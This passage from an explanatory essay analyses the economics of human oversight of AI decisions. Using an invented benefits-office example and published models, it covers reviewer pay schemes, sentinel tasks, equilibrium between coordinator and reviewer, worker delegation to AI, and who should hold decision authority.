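As accuracy approaches 100%, the reviewer has less room to improve it, so each further improvement must pay more. The required slope of the pay curve is proportional to 1 / (1 − accuracy). Adding up pay along that slope gives a logarithm, which grows slowly but without limit. As p falls from 10% to 1%, this bound doubles, while the bound for straight-line pay rises tenfold.

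The proof also requires a single pay rule to keep the reviewer working at every possible error rate. A coordinator who knows the error rate p can pay less by changing the rule as the AI improves. Suppose p is 1% in the invented example, and the office pays $82 for a batch of 100 files if every final answer is correct and nothing otherwise. The reviewer's best response is again to catch half of the errors. She then wins the bonus about 61% of the time, so she earns an average of about 50 cents a file instead of $50.

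This arrangement would probably cost more than it appears to, because the reviewer goes unpaid for four batches in ten even though she reads as carefully as the office wanted, and most people would want extra pay for that risk. The office must also know the correct answers for all 100 files. Its own expert, who errs on 4% of files, couldn't supply them for batches in which only one file in 200 is wrong.

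### Paying for corrections

Both theorems concern pay that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A correct final answer doesn't show whether the AI was right from the start or the reviewer fixed its error. The theorems don't cover a bonus for each AI error the reviewer corrects, because that bonus also depends on the AI's first answer.

Yin and colleagues don't analyse this kind of bonus, but their model implies its cost. With a bonus of B dollars per correction, the invented reviewer's best catch rate is q = B × p. At p = 1%, a catch rate of 50% requires a $50 bonus, but she collects it on only one file in 200, so the average cost is 25 cents a file. At p = 10%, the same catch rate requires a $5 bonus, and the average cost is still 25 cents a file.

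Bonuses this rare may still fail to motivate reviewers. A reviewer who reads 40 files a day would wait a week, on average, between bonuses. During that week, she has to keep believing that there are errors to find and that the office will pay her when she finds one. If she thinks the error rate p is 0.2% instead of 1%, the checking rate that is best for her drops from 50% to 10%. The office also has to establish whether she or the AI was right each time she changes an answer.

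If there are only two possible answers, she can also cheat by reversing every decision without reading the file. She would be right whenever the AI was wrong, so she would collect $50 on 1% of files, an average of 50 cents a file. Honest reading earns her only 12.5 cents a file after the cost of her effort, so the office would also have to penalize her for wrong changes.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that found both the benefit and the cheating. In it, 180 people classified distorted photographs, either by accepting an AI's answer or by solving the task themselves. One group earned £0.06 for each correct answer. Another earned £0.03, plus £0.03 if they had solved the task themselves. The last group earned £0.03, plus £0.06 if they had solved the task themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

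The targeted bonus made people less likely to accept the AI's answer when their own judgment would have been better, and it improved results. The flat bonus made people less accurate because they chased the extra money. Holstein and colleagues paid for independent work rather than for corrected errors. Their participants could earn a bonus every few photographs, so the experiment doesn't show whether a weekly bonus would work.

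### Sentinel tasks

Yin and colleagues instead propose using sentinel tasks to make errors more common. A sentinel task is a case with a known answer on which the AI's output is wrong, either because the coordinator planted the error or because the AI made it in the past. The coordinator mixes sentinels with ordinary files at a rate ρ, tells the reviewer the rate but not which files are sentinels, and pays her a bonus b for each sentinel she gets right.

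If the AI is right on 99% of files, a reviewer who clicks "accept" on everything passes 99% of ordinary tests but fails every sentinel. Sentinels are therefore the closest practical substitute for the spot check in the earlier game, which directly revealed whether the reviewer had read the file.

Theorem 4.1 gives her best response:

ρ × μ(b) × q′(e) = c′(e).

The sentinel rate ρ has taken the place of the AI error rate p, and the coordinator controls ρ. In the invented example, q = ρ × b. A sentinel on 5% of files and a $10 bonus give a catch rate of 50%, whether the AI errs on 10% of files or on 0.1%. The reviewer collects the bonus on half of the sentinels, so it costs

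5% × $10 × 50% = $0.25 a case.

Paying for correct answers would cost about $50 a case at p = 1%. The 25 cents covers only the bonus. The office must also pay the fee needed to get the reviewer to take the job and the cost of preparing the sentinels.

Yin and colleagues tested the scheme by simulating an organisation that buys human labels to estimate a statistic. One task used survey data to estimate approval of Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's messages after the 2020 election, and another estimated how two properties of proteins are related. Their method chose both which items to send to people and how to pay them. It was as precise as the alternatives but cost about 80% less on the survey task and about 70% less on the protein task.

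The simulated workers followed the same formulas as the theory, including the q²/2 cost of effort. The savings therefore depend on people responding as the model assumes, which the simulations did not test. The researchers also ran the survey test with workers who responded only 25% to 75% as strongly as the coordinator expected, and their method still came out ahead.

### Where sentinels can fail

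A reviewer who can recognise sentinels will read those and skip the rest. Her effort on an ordinary file depends on how likely she thinks it is to be a sentinel. If she puts the chance at 4% instead of 5%, her catch rate on ordinary files drops from 50% to 40%. If she can always tell which files are sentinels, her catch rate on ordinary files drops to zero, and the office pays bonuses without getting any of those files checked.

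Yin and colleagues argue that a reviewer usually can't tell whether a case is a sentinel without checking the answer, which is the work the office wants her to do. Their argument is most convincing when the sentinels are the AI's own past mistakes. But the office needs a supply of those mistakes, and a better AI produces them more slowly. Planted errors are easier to produce in bulk, but the office has to make them look like the AI's own. If a planted benefit amount is off by a few cents, a careful reviewer may reasonably let it pass, and if it is off by a factor of ten, she will notice it at a glance.

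Airport security uses a similar method. Screening software can insert a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag and then show the screener whether she caught it. A screener may never see a real bomb in her career, so a bonus for finding one wouldn't keep her alert.

The planted images may also help with a problem that money doesn't solve. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in *Nature* in 2005 that people searching images often miss items that rarely appear. Yin and colleagues' model doesn't include this effect, because its catch rate depends only on effort. If reading files resembles searching images, a reviewer who tries just as hard will miss a larger share of errors as the AI improves, and sentinels would help partly by making errors less rare. The comparison is limited because weapons have familiar shapes, while an AI's mistakes in a benefits file can take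 many forms.

Sentinels also don't stop the reviewer from reversing every answer. In a grant-or-refuse decision, doing so would win her every sentinel bonus, earning her 50 cents a file without reading any. The model rules this out by assuming that she either corrects an error or accepts the AI's answer. A real office would need to mix in files that the AI is known to have got right, and withhold the bonuses if she changed them.

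Test files take up the reviewer's attention. Suppose the office pays a flat $5 a file plus the sentinel bonus, and the reviewer reads 1,000 files at p = 1%. Fifty are sentinels, and she catches 25 of them. The other 950 contain 9.5 real errors on average, and she catches fewer than five. The office could plant errors in only 1% of files and raise the bonus to $50. The catch rate and the average bonus of 25 cents a file would stay the same, but the payments would become rare again.

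The 1,000 reviews cost $5,250, or about $1,100 for each real error prevented, compared with about $110 at p = 10%. Sentinels remove most of the extra cost of keeping the reviewer attentive, but the office still pays $5 for each file she reads, and almost all of those files were right to begin with.

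## What happens when coordinator and reviewer each respond to the other?

A coordinator who knows that reviewers read less closely when the AI is better will change how many files go to review. If a bigger pile also makes the reviewer less careful, the new plan will change how closely she reads, and the coordinator may then want to change the plan again. These adjustments stop only at an equilibrium, where neither wants to change given what the other is doing.

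*Who Should Do What?* models this interaction for settings where human oversight adds value but costs money. According to its abstract, a generalized Nash equilibrium describes stable ways of working together "under broad conditions", and overall performance improved in numerical experiments under accuracy and cost constraints. The abstract also lists theorems on when adaptive delegation produces effective cooperation and on how the collaboration changes as AI develops. It gives no payoffs, thresholds or effect sizes, so the game solved below keeps the paper's three options and kind of reviewer but uses payoffs invented for the benefits office.

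### A budget that depends on the reviewer's care

In an ordinary game, each player has a fixed set of actions, and the other players affect only how well each action turns out. In a generalized game, they can also affect which actions are available. In a generalized Nash equilibrium, each player chooses an action that the others' choices allow, and no player could do better by switching to another allowed action while the others' choices stay the same.

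The office needs the generalized version because of how it pays. The reviewer earns $5 for each correct final answer, so a reviewed file costs the office

$5 × (1 − p(1 − q)).

When the AI's error rate p is 10%, a review costs $4.50 on average if the reviewer accepts everything and $4.75 if she catches half of the errors. A budget of $3,000 covers 666 reviews in the first case and 631 in the second. A plan for 650 reviews is affordable only if she catches less than about 23% of the errors. If the office paid a flat $5 a review instead, the budget would always cover 600 reviews, and an ordinary Nash equilibrium would be enough.

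Yin and colleagues have a budget of the same kind. In their model, each file that a person labels costs a flat fee plus

sentinel rate × bonus × catch rate,

so a careful worker uses up the money sooner than a careless one. But their coordinator sets the pay and the plan first, knowing how workers will respond, which makes theirs a leader-follower problem.

The players in a game can also share a constraint. *Distributed generalized Nash equilibria computation of monotone games* (2017) includes a game with 14 workers and eight tasks. Each worker chooses how much to produce, and the reward for a task falls as its total output rises. Together the workers must produce exactly the amount each task requires, so each worker's options depend on what the other 13 choose. In the benefits office, only the coordinator has to stay within the budget.

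### When does an equilibrium exist?

The spot-check game had no equilibrium until the players could choose at random, so it isn't obvious that the office's game has one. The usual way to prove that it does is to look for a fixed point. For any catch rate, the coordinator has a best plan, and the reviewer's best response to that plan gives a new catch rate. If the new catch rate equals the original, that catch rate and that plan form an equilibrium.

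John Nash used a fixed-point theorem by Shizuo Kakutani in this way in 1950. Debreu extended Nash's analysis to a "generalized game" in 1952, according to HET Website's *Existence of Equilibrium*. A shopper is a natural example of a player in such a game, because prices determine what she can afford. Debreu and Arrow (1954), in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, then used the idea to show that an economy of producers and consumers can be in equilibrium. Debreu (1975) later called Kakutani's theorem the most powerful tool for existence proofs in economics.

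A standard version of the theorem guarantees an equilibrium if three conditions hold:

1. Each player chooses from a range of actions that is closed, bounded and has no gaps (in mathematical terms, a compact convex set).
2. Whatever the others do, a player has at least one action open. The set of open actions has no gaps, and it changes gradually as the others change theirs.
3. Payoffs change gradually with everyone's actions. As a player varies only their own action, their payoff never dips and then rises again (it is quasi-concave).

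The office meets the first condition if the coordinator can choose fractions of a case, which is a reasonable approximation with 1,000 cases. It meets the second because automating everything is free, so the coordinator always has a plan that leaves money to spare. This keeps the set of affordable plans from changing abruptly. It meets the third because the number of errors prevented, for a given catch rate, rises linearly with the number of reviews and expert decisions, and the reviewer's payoff rises to a single peak and then falls as she reads more closely.

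The third condition is the most likely to fail in a real office. Suppose a reviewer must spend ten minutes requesting records before she can catch anything. She may then be better off doing nothing than doing a little, and better off still doing a lot. The same problem arises in the model in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), where people and AI systems choose their effort and each task goes to whichever has the lower risk-adjusted cost. Without the third condition, an equilibrium still exists if players can randomise, but the model then predicts only how often a reviewer will read carefully, not a steady level of care.

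Francisco Facchinei and Christian Kanzow's survey of generalized Nash equilibrium problems covers these existence results and methods for computing the equilibria. In the benefits office, simple arithmetic is enough to find the equilibrium.

### Three regimes when money is unlimited

Suppose that each wrong decision costs the office $200 and that it can spend as much as it likes. The expert still charges $10 and errs on 4% of cases. Under the $5 pay rule, the reviewer's catch rate q is 5p, up to a maximum of 80%. It doesn't yet depend on how many files she receives, so the coordinator can put it straight into the cost of each option, including wages and errors:

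- Full automation: $200 × p
- Human decision: $10 + $200 × 4% = $18
- Human review: $5 × (1 − p(1 − q)) + $200 × p(1 − q)

| AI error rate (p) | Full automation | Human review | Human decision | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $4.00 | $8.51 | $18.00 | Automation |
| 5% | $10.00 | $12.31 | $18.00 | Automation |
| 10% | $20.00 | $14.75 | $18.00 | Review |
| 20% | $40.00 | $12.80 | $18.00 | Review |
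| 40% | $80.00 | $20.60 | $18.00 | Human decision |

Review is better than automation when it saves more than it costs. At a low error rate p, a review prevents p × 5p errors on average, which saves $1,000 × p², and it costs about $4.80. The saving equals the cost when p is about 7%. Above 16%, where the reviewer has reached her maximum catch rate, a reviewed case costs $5 + $39 × p. This equals the expert's cost of $18 when p is about 33%. Automation is therefore best below 7%, review from 7% to 33%, and human decision above 33%.

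At p = 5%, automation is the cheapest option even though the expert makes fewer errors than the AI. Switching a case from the AI to the expert prevents 0.01 errors on average, which saves $2 but costs $10. A coordinator who chose whichever was more accurate would pick the expert and pay an average of $8 too much per case.

The error rate above which review is worth its cost also depends on how the reviewer responds as errors become rarer. If she caught half of the errors however rare they were, review would be worth its cost whenever the AI's error rate, p, was above about 5%. A coordinator who expects this will pay for reviews that cost more than they save when p is between 5% and 7%.

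Replacing an AI that errs on 16% of cases with one that errs on 10% made reviewed cases less accurate, and it still leaves the office worse off when the coordinator is free to switch modes. A reviewed case costs $11.24 in wages and errors with the 16% AI and $14.75 with the 10% AI, and with the 10% AI the other two modes cost even more. If the pay rule stays the same, the office gains from replacing its 16% AI only if the new one errs on fewer than about 5.6% of cases, and the office should then stop reviewing.

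*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works out a benchmark in which the reviewer isn't a player at all. An AI agent takes many actions, and the coordinator chooses what share of them to leave unreviewed. The harm from an unreviewed action grows with that share, because errors spread through other actions that nobody checked. If β measures how fast they spread, the best unreviewed share is

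(review cost − harm) / (2β × harm),

where "harm" is the expected harm per unreviewed action before any spreading. In the book's example, the coordinator should leave 78% of actions unreviewed when this harm is about a third of the review cost, but only 8% when it is four-fifths. If harm exceeds the review cost, the coordinator should review everything. In the benefits office, an error on one application doesn't cause errors on others, so identical files all get the same treatment and the switch from one mode to another is abrupt.

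*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also finds a shift from collaboration to automation as AI improves, when the AI and the person share only a little information. This happens because people ignore the overlap between the AI's information and their own, a mistake that does more harm as the AI gets better.

### The same choice with $3,000

A limited budget changes which option is best. At p = 40%, the AI would make 400 errors if it decided all 1,000 applications. The office would send every case to the expert if it had unlimited money, but with $3,000 it should send none.

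An expert decision lowers the error rate on a case from 40% to 4%, so it prevents 0.36 errors for $10. A review lowers the rate to 8%, so it prevents 0.32 errors for $4.60. The budget covers either 300 expert decisions, leaving 292 errors, or 652 reviews, leaving about 191.

The coordinator should start upgrading reviews to expert decisions only after paying for all 1,000 reviews, which cost $4,600. Each upgrade then prevents a further 0.04 errors for an extra $5.40, or $135 per error prevented. That is less than the $200 an error costs, so the upgrades are worth buying if the office has the money.

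At p = 5%, by contrast, spending the whole $3,000 on reviews would prevent about eight errors at $385 each. If the office can return unspent money or use it elsewhere, it should automate everything. Otherwise, it may as well buy the reviews. So two offices with the same AI and staff could reasonably choose different modes if their accounting rules differ.

### When a bigger pile makes the reviewer less careful

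So far the reviewer has responded to the AI's accuracy but not to the coordinator's plan. Suppose now that reading becomes more tiring as the pile grows. If she reviews r files, catching a share q of the errors costs her

(q²/2) × (1 + r/1000)

dollars of effort per file. With 1,000 files, the same care is twice as tiring as with a handful. This formula is another invention, chosen for easy arithmetic.

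At p = 10%, catching a share q of the errors raises her expected pay by $5 × 10% × q, or 50 cents times q. She reads more closely until the extra pay no longer covers the extra effort, which gives

q = 0.5 / (1 + r/1000).

The coordinator now wants to prevent as many errors as possible with $3,000. An expert decision costs $10 and prevents 0.06 errors, or 6 errors per $1,000. A review costs $4.50 plus $0.50 × q and prevents 0.1 × q errors. Reviews prevent more errors per dollar when q is above about 28%, so the coordinator spends the whole budget on reviews above that level and on expert decisions below it.

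We can find the equilibrium by letting the two respond in turn:

1. If the reviewer starts with a catch rate of 50%, a review costs $4.75. The coordinator spends the whole budget on 632 reviews.
2. With 632 files, her best catch rate is 0.5 / 1.632, or 30.6%. A review now costs $4.65, so the budget covers 645.
3. With 645 files, her best catch rate is 30.4%. The coordinator still prefers review to experts and can still afford about 645.

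Neither the office nor the reviewer now wants to change. The office reviews 645 files, automates 355 and sends none to the expert. The reviewer catches 30.4% of the errors in her files, so she prevents 645 × 10% × 30.4%, or 19.6 errors. If extra files didn't tire her, the same budget would prevent about 32. Spending it all on the expert would prevent 18, so at this equilibrium having the option of review prevents fewer than two more errors.

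### What the coordinator gains by committing first

Suppose the coordinator instead announces a plan that the reviewer can rely on, knowing that her catch rate will follow the formula above. The coordinator can then choose r with its effect on q in view. If the rest of the budget goes to the expert, the number of errors prevented is

18 − 27x + 48.5x / (1 + x),

where x is r/1000. The 18 is what the expert alone would prevent with $3,000. The other terms add what the reviews prevent and subtract what the expert would have prevented with the same money. The total is highest when (1 + x)² = 48.5/27, which gives x = 0.34, or 340 reviews.

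| Plan at p = 10% | Reviews | Expert decisions | Automated | Catch rate | Errors prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert only | 0 | 300 | 700 | – | 18.0 |
| Equilibrium | 645 | 0 | 355 | 30% | 19.6 |
| Coordinator commits first | 340 | 141 | 519 | 37% | 21.1 |

The coordinator who commits has people look at 164 fewer files and still prevents 1.5 more errors, because this coordinator accounts for how added reviews affect the reviewer's care. At 645 reviews, one more review prevents 0.030 errors on the added file but makes the reviewer slightly less careful with all the others, which lets through 0.012 more errors. In equilibrium, the coordinator takes the catch rate as given and so ignores those 0.012 errors. When they are counted, the added review prevents about 0.018 errors for $4.60, while spending the same amount on the expert would prevent 0.028. The coordinator who commits stops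 at 340 reviews because another dollar then prevents the same number of errors whether it goes to the reviewer or the expert.

Once the reviewer is catching 37% of the errors, $1,000 spent on reviews at that rate would prevent about eight errors, compared with six if it were spent on expert decisions. A coordinator who can still move money will therefore be tempted to abandon the plan, cancel expert decisions and send the reviewer more files. A reviewer who expects this will pace herself for 645 files from the start.

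The order of play therefore depends on how reviews are scheduled and paid for. If the reviewer gets all her files in the morning and knows that no more will come, the coordinator has already committed. If files keep arriving through the day, she has to guess what else will come, and simultaneous play is the better model. The coordinator could also commit by booking and paying the expert in advance, leaving no money for extra reviews. Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), who study contracts that let an employer inspect the work, likewise treat random inspection with commitment as a separate case and ask when an equilibrium exists.

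In the spot-check game, commitment helped the coordinator without making the reviewer worse off, but here it cuts her pay from $3,000 to about $1,600 because much of the work goes to the expert. If she could commit first, she would choose a catch rate of about 28%, just high enough to keep the coordinator from switching to the expert. She would still earn $3,000 with less effort, and the office would prevent only 18 errors.

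Committing to a different pay rule could help the office far more than committing to a number of files. Yin and colleagues' coordinator chooses both the pay rule and the number of files. In one of their examples, the office expects to spend as much on bonuses as on flat fees when it sets the best bonus. The benefits office already pays a reviewer $5 to open a file, so it makes sense to spend a little more to have her read it well.

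Suppose the office pays the reviewer a flat $5 per review, makes 5% of the reviewed files sentinels and offers her about $24 for each sentinel she gets right. Her best catch rate is then 80%, even with a pile of 503 files, and each review costs $5.96 on average. She prevents about 38 errors on the files that are real applications, which are all but 25 of the pile. That is nearly twice as many as under the best plan with the old pay rule. The estimate leaves out the cost of preparing sentinels and assumes that she can't recognise them.

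### Can there be more than one equilibrium?

The workload game has only one stable pair of choices. If the reviewer's catch rate is above 28%, the coordinator buys between 632 and 647 reviews, and the reviewer's best response to any number in that range is a catch rate close to 30%. If the catch rate is below 28%, the coordinator buys no reviews, but the reviewer would then read any file she received closely enough to catch half of the errors, so the coordinator would do better to buy reviews.

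Even a unique equilibrium may be hard to reach. Suppose that larger piles are more tiring to review, so that effort costs (q²/2) × (1 + r/500). If the coordinator spends the whole budget on reviews, the catch rate falls to about 22%, and the expert becomes the better purchase. If the coordinator then stops buying reviews, the rested reviewer's catch rate would rise to 50%, and review would become the better purchase again. If the two kept taking turns responding to each other, this cycle would repeat forever.

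In equilibrium, the office uses 398 reviews and 115 expert decisions, and the catch rate is 27.8%. At that rate, a dollar spent on review prevents as many errors as a dollar spent on expert decisions, so the plan prevents 18 errors, no more than the expert would alone. The office therefore gains nothing from having review as an option. It could prevent 19.6 errors by committing to 170 reviews and 220 expert decisions.

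Several equilibria can exist if reviewing more files makes the reviewer better at her job, for example if the effort of checking is (q²/2) × (2 − r/1000). With no practice, she would catch only 25% of the errors, so the coordinator sends everything to the expert and she never gets any practice. With 640 files she catches 37%, so the coordinator keeps sending them. Both outcomes are stable, but the second prevents about 24 errors and the first only 18. A third equilibrium lies between them, but a small change by either player would move the office away from it. An office stuck in the first equilibrium could get out by committing to send the reviewer many files until she learns the work.

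Shared constraints can also produce many equilibria. Suppose the budget limited the reviewer as well, so that she could not earn more by reading more closely once the coordinator had allocated all $3,000. In the original workload game, any catch rate from 27.8% to 30.4% would then be an equilibrium, because even if she wanted to be more careful, there would be no money to pay for it. The number of errors prevented would range from 18 to 19.6, and the equilibrium conditions alone would not determine which outcome to expect. J. B. Rosen showed in 1965 how to select a single equilibrium in games with shared constraints by fixing how much weight the constraint has for each player, provided that their payoffs meet a strict form of concavity. In the office, it is simpler to write the contract so that only the coordinator is responsible for staying within the budget.

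### What if the players don't know the error rate or the catch rate?

The calculations above assume that both players know p, that the coordinator knows how the catch rate responds to the plan, and that the reviewer knows how effective her effort is. Yin and colleagues similarly assume that workers are all alike and know the pay rule, the AI's error rate and how effort affects their chance of catching an error. They leave workers who differ from each other, or who are still learning, to future research.

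A reviewer who underestimates the AI's error rate can undo the benefit of a good plan. Suppose the AI errs on 10% of cases but the reviewer believes the rate is 5%. Under the committed plan, with 340 files, she will catch about 19% of the errors instead of 37%. The office then prevents about 15 errors, fewer than the 18 it would have prevented by spending the whole budget on the expert.

The opposite mistake helps the office, at least for a while. If the reviewer believed that the AI erred on 20% of cases, she would catch about 75% of the errors, and a similar plan would prevent about 33 errors. The office therefore has a reason to exaggerate its AI's error rate. But the reviewer would find only half as many errors as she expected, and once she noticed, she might stop believing the error rates the office gave her.

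The coordinator's knowledge is likely to be just as poor, because the number of corrections depends on both how often the AI errs and how many of its errors the reviewer catches. If she corrects three files in every 100, the AI may err on 10% of files and she may catch 30% of the errors, leaving seven uncorrected. Or the AI may err on 3.75% and she may catch 80%, leaving fewer than one. In the first case, sending more files to the expert would prevent errors. In the second, the AI is already slightly more accurate than the expert, so replacing its decisions with the expert's would add errors. Sentinels can separate the two explanations because they measure the catch rate directly. Dividing the share of files she corrects by her catch rate then gives an estimate of the AI's error rate, p.

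A pilot can mislead the coordinator even if it measures both rates correctly. Suppose the office tries review on 340 files and finds a catch rate of 37%. It concludes that $3,000 would buy 640 reviews and prevent 24 errors. But with 640 files, the reviewer catches only about 30% of the errors, and the office prevents 19.5. That is worse than keeping the pilot's 340 reviews and spending the rest of the money on the expert. To see this in advance, the office would have to run the pilot with piles of different sizes.

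## What changes when the worker, not the coordinator, decides how to use the AI?

In many workplaces the worker chooses the mode. A lawyer with a brief to write can draft it herself, send in whatever the AI drafts, or have the AI draft it and then check the citations. These options are human decision, full automation and human review, and she picks whichever suits her. Her firm, the coordinator, sees only the finished brief, but it still pays for the work and bears most of the loss from errors.

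### How a small difference in skill changes the choice

*Delegation and Verification Under AI*, which Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in July 2026, works out what such a worker will do. She chooses how often to hand a task to the AI and how hard to check the result. If she spots an error, she does the task again from scratch. If p is the AI's error rate and h is hers, a task that she hands over and checks turns out right with probability

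(1 − p) + p × (share of the AI's errors she spots) × (1 − h).

The worker's payoff is what she gains from right results, minus what she loses from wrong ones and from the effort she puts in. The coordinator's payoff depends on the same results, but with different weights. An error usually hurts the coordinator more than it hurts the worker, and the coordinator bears only part of the burden of her effort.

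The paper illustrates this with invented figures. The worker gains 8 from a right result and loses 6 from a wrong one. The coordinator gains 14 or loses 12, and bears 30% of the cost of her effort. On her own she gets 75% of tasks right, and the AI gets 65% right. Take a fast worker, for whom doing a task by hand costs 1 unit of effort. If she spends s units on checking instead, she spots a share

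1 − 1/(1 + 2as)

of the AI's errors, where a is her checking ability. Solving for her best choice gives these results for three workers who differ only in a:

| Checking ability (a) | What she does | AI errors spotted | Right results | Her payoff | Coordinator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | Works by hand | – | 75.0% | 3.50 | 7.20 |
| 0.36 | Uses the AI and checks | 35% | 74.3% | 3.52 | 7.05 |
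| 0.60 | Uses the AI and checks | 50% | 78.1% | 3.93 | 8.01 |

The workers at 0.34 and 0.36 are almost equally good at checking. The weaker one would spot 33% of the AI's errors if she used it, and the stronger one spots 35%. But the switch point is at about 0.35, so the weaker worker does every task by hand and the stronger one hands every task to the AI. Neither wants to hand over half, because each task handed over changes her payoff by the same amount. Huang and colleagues show in an extension that workers would switch gradually if each additional task were harder to hand over.

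At the switch point, the worker is equally happy with or without the AI, but the coordinator loses about 0.2 when she starts using it. She accepts slightly more errors in return for less effort, while the coordinator loses more than she does from each error and gains less from the effort saved. The coordinator benefits only if the worker's checking ability exceeds about 0.39.

The loss is larger with a slower worker who is bad at checking. If doing the task by hand takes her 1.5 units of effort and her checking ability is 0.15, she does best by submitting the AI's answers unread. Her payoff rises from 3.0 to 3.1, and the coordinator's falls from 7.05 to 4.9.

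A better AI can cause the same switch. If the fast worker has a checking ability of only 0.1 and the AI gets 65% of tasks right, she works by hand and gets 75% right. If the coordinator then buys an AI that gets 70% right, she hands over everything unread, and the share of right results drops to 70%. She judges the AI correctly and acts rationally, since her own payoff rises from 3.5 to 3.8.

The general theorem is that, among workers who are equally fast by hand, the AI improves the coordinator's payoff only for those whose checking ability is above some threshold. The theorem requires that extra checking has diminishing returns, that better checkers catch more errors at the level of effort they choose, and that the coordinator loses enough from each error.

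Huang and colleagues also fit the model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. She got 17 entirely right alone and 15 with the AI's output, while the AI alone got 14. She took about a third less time with the AI. Huang and colleagues present this as a demonstration of how to estimate the model's quantities, not as a test of the model. The two-case difference could easily be due to chance. The fit also counts a case as handed over to the AI whenever the clinician sees its output, although a clinician may read the X-ray herself first.

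### Why the firm wants more checking than the worker does

In that model, the worker and coordinator disagree because they lose different amounts from errors. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, Anyan Qi and Mengxin Wang show that a worker and a firm can disagree even if both want as many successful projects as possible and both understand the AI. This is because the firm pays for the AI each time the worker starts a project, while the worker pays nothing for it.

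Their worker has a fixed number of hours. Each project takes her some time to set up, t₀, and then some time to check, t. Checking for time t catches a share 1 − e^(−t) of the AI's errors, so she completes

hours / (t₀ + t) × (1 − p × e^(−t))

projects successfully. Checking for longer makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer of them. Her best checking time satisfies

t + t₀ + 1 = e^t / p,

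unless p is 1/(1 + t₀) or less, when she does best not to check at all. If set-up takes an hour, she stops checking once the AI fails on half of the projects or fewer, because she gets more successes by starting another project than by repairing the last one.

In an invented example, the worker has 100 hours, and set-up takes one hour per project. Each success earns the firm $100, and the AI costs the firm $10 per project. Without checking, 71% of the AI's attempts fail. The table shows the outcomes for different beliefs she might hold about that failure rate.

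| Failure rate she believes | Minutes after set-up | Projects | Successes | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI available | 69 | 47 | 31.8 | $3,178 |
| 100% (the AI is useless) | 69 | 47 | 36.1 | $3,146 |
| 79% | 47 | 56 | 38.0 | $3,235 |
| 71% (correct) | 37 | 62 | 38.2 | $3,205 |
| 50% | 0 | 100 | 29.3 | $1,929 |

A worker who judges the AI correctly checks each project for 37 minutes. The firm would prefer 47, because she would then do fewer projects, more carefully, and use less AI. The difference costs the firm only $30. A worker who wrongly believes the AI fails half the time stops checking, starts 100 projects and finishes fewer than she would without the AI. The firm also pays for the AI on all 100, so its profit is 40% lower than if she had judged the AI correctly.

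The paper's main propositions cover these cases more generally:

- If the worker judges the AI correctly, a better AI never reduces the number of successes.
- If she overestimates it, she checks too little. When she overestimates it by more than a certain factor, successes fall over part of the range as the AI improves, and at some point they drop below the level without AI. Profit falls faster than successes do.
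- If she underestimates it, a better AI still never reduces successes, but she gets less out of it.
- The firm always wants at least as much checking as a correctly informed worker provides, as long as the AI costs less per project than a success earns. Overestimating the AI widens this gap. The gap also grows as the AI improves if the AI is expensive enough compared with what a success earns.

The "factor" in these results is how much the worker exaggerates the benefit of a larger AI system. In the example it is 2, so she believes the failure rate is the square of the true one (0.71² is about 0.5). The paradox depends on this factor staying the same while the AI improves. If she learned from experience to exaggerate less, the drop in successes would be smaller or wouldn't happen. Qi and Wang argue that workers learn slowly because AI systems change often and perform differently from task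 to task.

The firm can benefit when a worker slightly underestimates the AI. The worker in the table who believes that the AI fails 79% of the time checks for exactly as long as the firm wants, so telling her the true rate would cost the firm $30. Correcting a worker who overestimates the AI always raises profit in the paper's calculations. The firm could also charge workers for part of the AI's cost, which makes them check for longer, but if it charges too much, they stop using the AI.

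All of this assumes the worker always has another project to start. In a benefits office with 1,000 applications, finishing a file early doesn't create a new one. A worker there has less reason to rush, unless the office pays per file or sets a quota.

### Who should have the final say?

A coordinator who wants more effort from the worker could give her more authority. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, ask when that is worth doing. In their model, the worker puts in effort to learn which option is best, and she and the coordinator may prefer different options.

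In another example with invented figures, a manager is hiring. The best candidate for the company is worth 100 to it, and the manager's favorite is worth 80. The manager values hiring her favorite at 1 and hiring the company's best candidate at 0.5. The AI identifies the company's best candidate with probability E and otherwise recommends nobody. The manager identifies her favorite with probability e, and reaching that probability lowers her payoff by e²/2.

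If the manager decides, she hires her favorite when she has found one and otherwise follows the AI. Her best effort is 1 − 0.5E. If the AI decides, her search matters only when the AI finds nobody, so her best effort drops to 1 − E. When E is 50%, she finds her favorite 75% of the time if she decides and 50% if the AI does. The company gets an average of 72.5 if she decides and 70 if the AI does, even though the AI's objective always matches the company's. Once E exceeds two-thirds, the company does better if the AI decides.

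Authority motivates her only because she dislikes the AI's choice. If she liked the company's best candidate as much as her own favorite, she would work equally hard either way, and the company might as well let the AI decide. At the other extreme, the AI should always decide if its reliability E is at least as high as the value of her favorite relative to the best candidate, which is 80% here. (For this effort cost, the working paper turns the ratio of efforts upside down and so implies that the AI should always decide. The figures here come directly from its payoff formulas.)

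Athey and colleagues distinguish four kinds of AI by who decides and whether the coordinator would want the AI to be better:

| Kind of AI | Who decides | Conditions | What the coordinator wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | AI | The AI is very reliable and nearly unbiased | The best AI possible |
| Augmentation | Worker | The AI is fairly weak, the worker wants much the same as the coordinator, and her effort hardly drops as the AI improves | A better AI |
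| Unreliable | AI | The worker's aims differ and the AI could be strong, but her effort still matters when it finds nothing, and drops sharply as it improves | An AI less reliable than it could be |
| Antagonistic | Worker | The AI is fairly weak and the worker wants much the same as the coordinator, but her effort drops sharply as the AI improves | An AI biased towards choices she dislikes |

An antagonistic AI gives the worker a reason to search, because if she finds nothing she has to accept its choice. The AI's bias must hurt her sufficiently more than it hurts the coordinator. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) describes a hiring manager who prefers people like herself. An unbiased AI could provoke her into reading every application so that she can argue for her favorite. She would work harder, but the company would be no closer to unbiased hiring.

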